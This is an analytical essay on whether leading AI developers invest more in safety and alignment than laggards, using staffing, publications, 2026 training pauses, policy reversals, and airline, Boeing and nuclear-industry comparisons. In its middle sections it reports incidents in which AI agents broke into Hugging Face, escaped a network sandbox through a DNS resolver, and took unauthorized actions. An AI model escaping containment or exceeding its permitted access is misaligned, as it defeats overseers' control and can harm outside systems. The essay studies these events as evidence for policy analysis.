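Safety team sizes also vary widely around the average. OpenAI had roughly 200 safety staff, while reports put xAI's team at two or three. If those figures belong to the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together had about 170. Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees (Olson, 2026), so even if all 170 worked there, they would make up less than 9% of its staff. That seems low for a company so closely associated with safety, and a different definition of safety staff could easily change it.

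Fast hiring can lower safety staff's share of the workforce even if none of them leave. Three days after the column appeared, reports emerged that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If the workforce doubled and the safety staff stayed at 200, their share would halve, but they could do as much work as before.

### Counting publications

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards. A Gemini model used each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The paper then fits a statistical trend to the share of each company's publications that are about safety.

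OpenAI's share rose, Google DeepMind's rose slightly, and Anthropic's fell steadily. The companies' reputations would suggest the opposite. These trends also fit poorly with the hypothesis that leaders invest more, because Anthropic was catching up with the frontier during those years and OpenAI was losing a clear lead.

The evidence is weak, though. OpenAI's 59 posts come to about six a year, so a few titles could change its trend. A front-page blog post represents a different amount of work from a paper in an index. Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research on a separate blog, which a count of its main blog would miss. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* also suggests that the people building Anthropic's products may simply have started to publish more.

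Secrecy is a more serious problem for estimates based on publications, because how much a lab keeps secret depends on competition. Suppose a lab runs 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects, and publishes half of its safety projects and a tenth of its capability projects. Safety then makes up 56% of its publications but only 20% of its projects. If a rival gets closer and the lab responds by publishing only one in 20 of its capability projects, safety's share of publications rises to 71%, even though the lab's research hasn't changed.

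### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

The promise covered a fixed amount of computing power, so its share of OpenAI's total would have shrunk as the company bought more. If that total tripled every year, the promised 20% would fall to 6.7% after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three.

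Even so, OpenAI didn't deliver the computing power it had promised, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team who spoke to Fortune in May 2024. They said that the team's computing budget never came close to 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The team also never learned how OpenAI meant to spread the promised amount over the four years.

Sutskever and Leike left that same month, and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its remaining members elsewhere in the company. Leike joined Anthropic after criticising OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025). In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), a former researcher says that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on AGI safety had left by August 2024. OpenAI continued alignment research in other teams, so we can't tell from Superalignment's closure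 how the company's total spending on alignment research changed.

OpenAI was the clear leader when it promised the team chips. If the slack that comes with a lead were enough to produce alignment research, the team should have received them. One explanation is that OpenAI's success made the chips more valuable for serving ChatGPT's millions of users and defending the company's lead. But Sutskever had also taken part in the board's brief removal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, so the team may have lost influence for reasons that had little to do with rivals.

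### Do leaders spend more?

The table lists each developer's competitive position and the best available evidence on its safety spending. The last column gives overall grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Its winter 2025 index rated eight companies on 35 indicators.

| Developer | Capability rank, November 2026 | Computing power, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Spending or proxy | Grade, winter 2025 |
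|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First | 1,190,000 | 6% of research computing in one week of July 2026 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Second | 1,743,000 | About 200 safety staff, early 2026 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Third | 1,583,000 | Safety share of publications rising slightly to 2025 | C |
| Meta | Below third | 996,000 | Grade only | D |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Below third | 615,000 | Two or three safety staff, early 2026 | D |
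| DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | Below third | Less than any of the above | Grade only | D, D and D− |

The ranks come from Artificial Analysis' index, although the top two tie on Epoch AI's.

The grades measure much more than research budgets, including how openly a company describes its precautions. Every company received a D or worse on "existential safety", the part closest to controlling superhuman systems, according to EA Crux Project's *Lab Safety Culture*. The grades are also about a year older than the capability ranks, and Meta in particular has since released much stronger models.

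Leaders very probably spend more than laggards in absolute terms. The three developers with the best models also have the most computing power and the highest grades, and a different definition is unlikely to close a gap between 200 people and three. A leader can also outspend a laggard while devoting a smaller share of its resources. If every developer used the same fraction of its computing power for research, OpenAI could match Anthropic's safety research by devoting 4.1% of its research computing to safety. Google DeepMind would need 4.5%, Meta 7.2% and SpaceXAI 11.6%.

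It is much less clear whether leaders spend a larger share. SpaceXAI's share must have been tiny in early 2026, since three people are under 1% of any workforce larger than 300. The figures don't show how the shares compare among the top three. Anthropic has the least computing power of the three but the joint-highest grade, so grades within the group don't follow resources. Meta has more than four fifths of Anthropic's computing power but a D, which suggests that resources alone don't produce safety work.

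### What else could explain the pattern

Olson writes that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they believed it took safety too lightly. They therefore cared about alignment before they had a product to sell, let alone a leading one. Their motive now has some legal backing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, says the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board.

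It is hard to judge how much this will matter under pressure. Mowshowitz reads the same filing as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and as warning that the business will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI.

A developer's funding is a separate question from its competitive position. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. A $1 billion alignment programme would use less than 1% of what remains, so cash is unlikely to limit the company's research. Shortages of chips and experienced researchers are more plausible limits.

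Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory can draw on parent companies that earn their money elsewhere, so their budgets depend less on how their latest models perform. This also makes their spending figures harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that it is uncertain how much of DeepMind's computing power and research supports Google's ordinary business. If half of DeepMind's research had nothing to do with frontier AI, a 3% share for safety there could reflect the same priority as a 6% share at Anthropic.

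Researchers' own preferences also affect spending. Lazzaro (2024) suggested that distrust of OpenAI's leadership might be helping rivals such as Anthropic to recruit. Whether a company is leading or trailing, it might fund alignment research partly to keep researchers who could easily leave. Their departures can make comparisons between companies misleading. Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic widened the difference in alignment expertise between the two companies without adding anyone to the field.

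Law can affect the ratings more than it affects the research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that several recent American state laws require companies to describe their safety practices publicly. A company that complies may earn a better grade for openness without hiring any alignment researchers. The Chinese developers all trail the American leaders and are regulated by a different government, so any comparison of leaders with laggards is partly a comparison of two countries.

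Causation may also run the other way, from safety work to competitive position. InstructGPT showed that alignment research could make a product much more attractive, and ChatGPT grew out of the same methods. Olson attributes some of Anthropic's "ruthless efficiency" to its mission-obsessed culture, and Fortune reports that the company's commitment to safety appears to have attracted top engineers. If safety work helped Anthropic and OpenAI get ahead, they could rank high and spend heavily even if being ahead gives a company no extra reason to spend. Safety work can't be essential for reaching the frontier, though, since xAI got close with almost no safety staff.

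### Data that would separate the causes

Separating these causes would take a record of each developer's spending over several years. A company's founding mission stays roughly constant, so it can't explain why the company's spending rises in one year and falls in the next. The causes predict different changes:

| If this drives alignment spending | The record should show |
|---|---|
| Slack from being ahead | The share rises as a developer's lead widens |
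| A lead to protect | The share falls when a laggard moves into first place |
| Pressure to catch up | The share falls when a developer drops behind |
| Founding mission | The share stays steady as rank and income change |
| Money | Spending rises after fundraising, even if rank doesn't change |
| Staff preferences | Spending rises where researchers threaten to leave, and follows them if they go |
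| Law | Every developer under the law changes at about the same time |
| Safety work that creates a lead | Spending rises first and rank improves later |

Anthropic's sale of shares could help test the money explanation, because it would bring in cash on a date unrelated to any model release. A surprise release by a rival would test the effect of competitive position. Suppose such a release eliminates Alder's lead, and over the next year Alder's safety share falls from 6% to 5%, while the share at labs whose position didn't change rises from 4% to 4.5%. The estimated effect of losing the lead is then a fall of 1.5 percentage points. With so few frontier developers, researchers would need many such events before they could trust the estimate. They would also need to know how large a lead each developer expected to have.

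Some of this information may become available. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data to monitor measures like the 6%, and that the company argues computing power is among the easiest inputs to verify. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls for every frontier company to publish audited figures of this kind.

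Outsiders could not tell from totals alone whether "safety research" meant work on superhuman systems. Dean and Larsen suggest that a company publish descriptions of about 30 projects drawn at random from the research it classes as having little effect on capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Outsiders could then estimate the share of that research's computing power that went to alignment. If 6 of the 30 were alignment projects, the estimate would be 20%, but with such a small sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to nearly 40%.

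## What developers did when rivals pressed them

Until developers publish several years of audited spending, the best evidence of how competition affects them is what they did as their competitive positions changed. These are the main cases since 2024:

| Date | Developer and its position | What changed | Decision affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI, ahead but losing its lead | Closed its Superalignment team | Alignment research |
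| April 2025 | OpenAI, under pressure from Google and DeepSeek | Allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival went without them | Safety effort |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, roughly level with its rivals | Closed its mission alignment team | None directly |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, near the front with less computing power than OpenAI | Dropped a promise not to train models without adequate safeguards | Restraint |
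| July–August 2026 | OpenAI, behind Anthropic on most benchmarks | Paused some training and expanded monitoring | Restraint and safety effort |
| July–August 2026 | Anthropic, first on most benchmarks | Paused some training and moved engineers to security | Restraint and safety effort |
| 20 September–1 October 2026 | OpenAI, at or near the front | Stopped running its most capable models | Restraint |
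| November 2026 | Anthropic, joint first | Delayed its next model and moved staff to alignment and security | All three |
| Autumn 2026 | Chinese developers, months behind | Published more safety tests and held some models back | Safety effort and restraint |

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy on which capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards they need. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it first confirmed that the risk had changed, announced the adjustment, checked that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

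The reasoning behind the clause is that a safeguard prevents less harm once people can get the same capability elsewhere. Suppose the safeguards at Alder, the invented lab, prevent 100 cyberattacks a year. If a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards and the people behind 80 of those attacks switch to it, Alder's safeguards prevent only 20 attacks at the same cost. There may also be a commercial reason for the clause, since strict safeguards can drive away customers when a rival has none.

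The argument works for misuse but much less well for loss of control. A rival's carelessness doesn't make Alder's system less likely to escape, so Alder's precautions against an escape lose value only if the rival's system is likely to cause the same catastrophe first.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026). According to PC Gamer, Anthropic replaced the old language about pausing with promises to put safeguards in place and publish safety evaluations. It also committed to matching its rivals' safety efforts.

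Time magazine reported a further condition, that Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This policy closely matches the hypothesis that a leader has the slack to be careful. In December 2025, Anthropic had about two thirds of OpenAI's computing power, so in February it could reasonably believe it was not in a position to stop.

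Anthropic described the revision as a pragmatic response to a changed political and competitive landscape. Politics may have contributed, since the Pentagon blacklisted the company around the same time for refusing to allow its technology in autonomous weapons (Voss, 2026, *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*). The old promise may also have become impossible to keep, because nobody knows how to guarantee the safety of a much stronger system in advance.

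OpenAI's clause allows it to weaken its safeguards if a rival is careless, and Anthropic has committed to matching rivals that have stronger safeguards. A company could honour either policy without funding any alignment research.

Rivals' behavior can also make a developer more likely to pause. Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer that expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. A developer that would stop if others stopped has a problem of trusting them to do so, not the prisoner's dilemma named in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

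### The teams OpenAI closed

OpenAI's closing of its Superalignment team is the only case here in which a developer clearly disbanded a group researching superhuman systems. OpenAI closed the team less than a year after promising it a fifth of the company's computing power. OpenAI still led in May 2024, but Google was catching up, and OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model the day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI said it closed the team to integrate the team's work across its research, and it disputed Leike's criticism that it had put products ahead of safety. Apart from competition, the earlier fight over Altman's removal may have contributed.

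The similarly named mission alignment team had a different job, which was to explain OpenAI's mission to its staff and the public. OpenAI set the team up in September 2024 and closed it in February 2026, when it had about half a dozen members. The company called this a routine reorganisation. Competition may have played a part, because two months earlier Altman had declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Whether or not it did, the closure is weak evidence about alignment research, because that was not the team's job.

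The team's head, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist and had left by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, had also left by then. OpenAI therefore lost experienced safety staff both when it was clearly ahead and when it was not, so its rank alone is unlikely to explain the departures.

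### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI slowed down in 2026 after accidents. In late July, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. By the time OpenAI described the pause on 18 August, it had a second reason for caution, which was that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and gave priority to safety and alignment work when it moved paused work to more secure systems.

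OpenAI was behind its main rival, Anthropic, when it paused. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), published in late July, put Anthropic's models at the top of most independent benchmarks and reported that Anthropic's valuation had overtaken OpenAI's in May. The pause is therefore evidence against the idea that only a leader can hold back, although OpenAI was not far behind and knew how capable Astra was. OpenAI may also have wanted to keep its researchers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of them would have left without a pause.

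The second pause followed another escape, on 20 September. An agent that was supposed to have no internet access found it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses, and used it to send queries to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI stopped running its most capable models until it had fixed the problem and attacked its own system to test the fix. The pause ended on 1 October.

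OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays" from the new security measures in August but gave no total. The two pauses lasted about 25 days, and the frontier advances about one point on Epoch AI's index in that time at its average pace. OpenAI may have lost less than that, because other research continued and most of the computing power taken from Astra experiments went to other models. It may also have lost more, because the biggest run stayed on hold after the first pause. OpenAI did not fall far behind, since it was level with Anthropic on the index by mid-November.

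Financial markets could have made these pauses more expensive. Heath (2026) suggests in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that a publicly traded company would have faced a strong market reaction. OpenAI was still private, but it and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares. Mills (2026) argues in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that both companies face pressure to keep improving their models to justify valuations in the trillions.

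### Whether Anthropic slowed too

Anthropic first responded publicly on 14 August, with a 186-page report arguing that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards described there. Axios called this a "script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. Anthropic was in the lead and about to sell shares, so it had a commercial reason to take this view. But its incidents had also been less severe, because its testers had accidentally given its models internet access, and the models had not broken out of a secure environment.

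About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some work. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of the riskier reinforcement learning. It also moved around 150 product engineers, equal to about 7% of its March staff, to security, reliability and privacy. Each team had to meet set security standards before returning to its usual work.

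These pauses followed incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, so they were probably not a response to OpenAI's announcement. Two developers in different competitive positions slowed parts of their work at about the same time, after similar accidents. Neither developer's slowdown led to a general one, and there is no sign that Google, Meta or SpaceXAI stopped training because OpenAI did.

### Amodei's case for pacing

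In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in mid-September, Amodei then argued for slowing the whole industry. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical group. He feared that a similarly misaligned but more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He considers current models a rich source of evidence and believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. His case for restraint therefore depends on developers using the extra time for alignment research.

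The plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators, working inside the company, the kind of access that employees have. They check its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess whether its models and training methods are aligned.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, partly because of antitrust law.
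3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. That fits its earlier position, which Quartz (2026) reported in June, that a pause by one lab would change who leads without starting the wider deliberation that is needed. Evaluators inside a company don't slow it much, but rivals need a way to check one another's promises before they agree to a limit.

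*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. A week earlier, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) had quoted OpenAI's Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had a shared set of safety standards. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives are dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

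All three companies' support for a slowdown is weak evidence about the effect of competitive position, because each could gain from one. A common limit might preserve Anthropic's lead, give OpenAI time to repair its security, and give SpaceXAI time to catch up. Concessions that a company makes before its rivals agree to match them are more informative.

### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company did this to improve security and alignment, and not in response to any particular incident.

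Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to a TechCrunch report cited in AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026). This is the clearest recent case of a leading developer shifting people towards alignment research, but the total doesn't separate alignment staff from security staff. Few of them may be working on problems specific to superhuman systems.

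*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. If a lab trained six such models a year, one after another, the waits would total 12 weeks. The real delay would be shorter, since researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

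Six weeks is a long pause when the leading developers are so close together. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On Epoch AI's index, six weeks of average progress is about 1.6 points, or a third of the margin by which Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the previous record.

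Anthropic went from rejecting a unilateral pause in February to imposing a delay on itself in November, although its founding mission had not changed. Over the same months it rose to the top of the rankings and became much richer, raising $81 billion in a share sale on 19 November. This fits the hypothesis that success gives a developer room to be careful. Money fits as the source of that room better than a lead does, because OpenAI had already matched Anthropic's published scores when Amodei announced the delay. Anthropic might still have had a larger lead in unreleased models.

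However, the summer's accidents are an equally good explanation, since they gave Anthropic new evidence of the danger and also led OpenAI to slow down. Public pressure for regulation was growing too. Pretraining is also an early stage, so a six-week delay there may delay a release by less if later stages go faster.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that influence on rivals is another reason for a leader to invest in safety. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This "race to the top" also depends on others adopting the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. He thinks it works for any company but best for the leader, although being ahead also speeds up the whole field. If he is right, spillovers to rivals are part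 of the return that a mission-driven leader wants from its research. However, he is assessing his own strategy, so he is hardly a neutral source.

He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. For example, *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that Anthropic held its Mythos model back for four months. This restraint doesn't show whether the company spent more on alignment research during those months.

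### Pressure from staff

In July 2026, employees of several developers signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier, which asked the American government to help develop tools for deliberately pacing AI. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic's signatures equal roughly a quarter of its March headcount. Fortune (2026) explains that the signatories appealed to the government because a company that slowed down alone could fall behind less cautious rivals.

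The order of those four companies matches their rank at the time fairly well, but Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI. Staff at the leading companies also see the strongest models first, so they may have had more reason for alarm.

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped believing that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Those models were far ahead of the public ones, and both companies had struggled to control them in tests. Some employees expected to fix the problem, others wanted to stop training, and some were debating whether the companies should keep such models for their own use. OpenAI acknowledged that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic replied that a model isn't safe just because it stays inside the company.

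Keeping a model internal may be weaker evidence of restraint if the developer uses it to build the next model, because the developer then gives up sales without slowing its development.

Experienced researchers can pressure a developer by threatening to leave, but they may be slow to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that the companies continually have "conflicted feelings" about whether they should stop. Staff pressure also affects research and restraint differently, because a company can give a researcher more computing power for alignment without slowing down, but it can't satisfy a researcher who thinks training should end without doing so.

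### Developers that trail

Developers that were behind have sometimes asked others to slow down. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems stronger than GPT-4 for six months, and founded xAI the same month. The leading developers did not pause. A newcomer loses little by making such a request, since a pause would give it time to catch up, but Musk had also warned about the dangers of AI for years.

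Chinese developers provide a better test because several of them changed their own conduct. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026, of which only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. Since then:

- Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, with outside tests for the most serious risks.
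- DeepSeek has paid an outside group to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.
- Moonshot has reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 and released it in stages.
- Alibaba has added safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.

Reporting, testing and reducing a model's hacking ability are safety effort, while staging or withholding a release is restraint. We can't infer from any of these how much the companies spend on alignment research.

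Competitive position does not explain the change well, because these companies were behind the American leaders both before and after it. Thorbecke points to the debate abroad and to pressure at home, where officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life of an AI system. In September, the government also added loss of control to its AI safety framework. Several companies under one government changed course within weeks, so law or the expectation of it is a likely cause. Another likely cause is that their models had become capable enough to be dangerous, which happens later for companies that are behind.

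How these companies release their models also affects which precautions are worth taking. Many publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run and modify it. A developer can't monitor copies on other people's computers, and users can train away a model's refusals. Its most useful precautions therefore come before release, such as removing a dangerous ability or not publishing the strongest version's weights. These precautions can drive customers away, but openness can also attract customers. Mills reports that some see open-weight models as safer as well as cheaper alternatives.

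In Thorbecke's account, the work closest to alignment research came from outside these companies. Researchers at a Shanghai laboratory linked to Fudan University ran safety tests on five of the top open-weight models. They detected early but measurable signs of abilities that could lead to a loss of control. Chinese developers can use those results without paying for them.

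## Competition and safety in airlines, nuclear power, chemicals and oil

Frontier developers have a short record, and their ranks change within weeks. Older dangerous industries have decades of accounts and accident reports, and some of their companies stayed rich or poor, ahead or behind, for long enough to change what they spent on safety. Each industry can test a hypothesis about AI, although the stand-ins for competitive position, alignment research and catastrophe differ from case to case:

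| Case | Competitive position | Closest thing to alignment research | Catastrophe | What the case tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Profit margin and size | None (maintenance, training and newer aircraft are safety effort) | A crash | Whether slack makes companies careful |
| Boeing 737 MAX | An established maker losing orders to a rival's new aircraft | None (testing and safety analysis are safety effort) | Two crashes | Whether companies cut corners to catch up |
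| Nuclear power | How well a plant runs compared with others | Research that utilities pay for jointly | A meltdown | Whether a shared danger makes companies cooperate |
| Chemicals | Size and public profile | None (codes of practice are safety effort) | A toxic release | Whether voluntary promises work |
| Offshore oil | Size | Research into sealing wells and cleaning up spills | A blowout | Whether companies fund shared research before a disaster |

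### Airlines after good and bad years

If financial slack makes a company more careful, an airline should have fewer accidents after a profitable year. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this on 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She could not observe their safety spending, so she used each airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) to predict its accident rate a year later. Accidents also lower profits, and using the earlier year's margin keeps that effect out of the comparison. She also controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes that affected every airline in a given year.

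A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the sample's accident rate in the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. It becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline only with itself over time, which is evidence against the idea that the association exists only because some managers are good at both profits and safety.

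The effect depended on size. Rose also studied incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of serious harm, at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. Her estimates from comparing each airline with itself imply these changes for every extra percentage point of margin:

| Airlines | Accidents | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.7% fewer | 4.1% fewer |
| Medium | 1.8% fewer | 2.7% fewer |
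| Large | 0.7% fewer (could easily be zero) | 0.7% more |

The accident figures are too imprecise to prove that small airlines differ from large ones. The incident figures are precise enough, but careful airlines may report more of their incidents. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to borrow, or that regulators may watch them more closely, but her data can't distinguish between these explanations.

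This evidence concerns profits more than market position. An airline can be very profitable without leading its market, and safety at the largest airlines hardly changed with profits. By analogy, a bad year would have little effect on alignment research at Google and more at a developer that depends on its next round of funding.

Several earlier studies found little connection between airlines' finances and accidents, perhaps because they had too few accidents to detect one. *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* (Raghavan and Rhoades, 2005) used more years of data from after the United States stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, and again found that lower profitability was associated with more accidents.

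By contrast, a study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that accidents were most likely at airlines close enough to a profit goal for a small saving to matter. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University based each airline's goal on its own recent performance. According to BYU, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% that an airline's results differed from the goal, in either direction. Race models make a similar prediction about close rivals, but Madsen compared airlines with their own past results, not with another company.

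Safety seems to play little part in how airlines compete for passengers, who can't easily judge an airline's maintenance. The economist Ian Savage argues that we should expect profit-seeking airlines to offer different levels of safety, as they do with comfort, but that market failures leave the mainstream ones similarly safe.

A company with a large share of the aviation market has another reason to care about safety, because fear of flying reduces demand across the whole market. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the American commission's 2011 report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, discusses aviation. In the 1950s, only a fifth of Americans were willing to fly, and there were 14 or 15 major accidents a year. To sell more airliners, Boeing needed passengers to trust flying, and it worked closely with the regulator on safety. By 1991, airlines flew ten to twenty times as many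 flights and had four or five major accidents a year, so the rate per flight had fallen by more than 95%. Better technology and regulation also contributed, but Boeing behaved much like the large group member in Olson's theory, which gains enough from a shared benefit to pay for it.

### Boeing's answer to a rival's launch

Boeing changed its plans when Airbus threatened its sales. Airbus launched the A320neo in December 2010, with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. The following month, the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737, and that the right answer was probably an entirely new aircraft, perhaps ready by the end of the decade. In the spring, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. By August,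 Boeing had launched the 737 MAX, its old design with new engines.

This account comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. The 737 MAX's larger engines made it unstable in some conditions, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS acted on readings from a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

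The investigators blame "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo, among other causes. They found several decisions that saved money or time:

- In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the testing of the aircraft's electronics and considered cutting 8,000 hours of work in an engineering simulator.
- In 2013, managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a second, computed measure of airspeed. It would have cost money and might have forced airlines to retrain pilots in simulators, which Boeing was determined to avoid.
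- The same year, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training.

All three reduced safety effort, and Boeing chose the launch over a slower plan that it had preferred. The case fits the hypothesis that companies cut corners to catch up. It also shows that an established company can do this as soon as a rival's product threatens to take its customers.

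Lack of money is a poor explanation for Boeing's choice to put new engines on an old aircraft instead of developing a new one. One analyst had estimated that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and new engines $3 billion. From 2013 to 2019, Boeing paid $17.4 billion in dividends and spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares, which together is more than eight times the $7 billion difference.

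Competition with Airbus is not the whole explanation either. Many current and former employees trace the decline to Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, after which they felt financial targets began to outweigh engineering. Boeing had designed the 787 from scratch before the A320neo existed, yet regulators grounded it in January 2013 after battery fires, and investigators again found flawed safety assumptions and weak oversight.

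The project's chief engineer approved a more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016, but he later told the committee's staff that he had not known it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. So the company may not have knowingly chosen the schedule over safety. A hurried organisation can take risks that its leaders don't know about, and an AI developer's policies on acceptable risk would not prevent that.

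### What Three Mile Island changed

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The plant contained the damage, but *Changing Business as Usual* links the public reaction to more than three decades in which the American nuclear industry did not expand, so one company's accident stopped every company's growth.

The Price-Anderson Act also made operators share the cost of one another's accidents. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other plants have to contribute. The total cover was originally $560 million and later rose to $9.3 billion. With about 100 reactors in the country, a very serious accident at one could then cost the owners of the others nearly $90 million per reactor.

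After the Three Mile Island accident, the US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its plants. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits the idea to a panel appointed by President Carter. Devanney, in a personal blog that is very critical of the government regulator, credits insurance, arguing that operators acted once they realised they were insuring one another. The two accounts are compatible, since the panel could have recommended INPO and insurance could have given companies a reason to fund it. *Hostages of Each Other*, a book about the industry after the accident by the political scientist Joseph Rees, treats the success of the industry's self-regulation as surprising.

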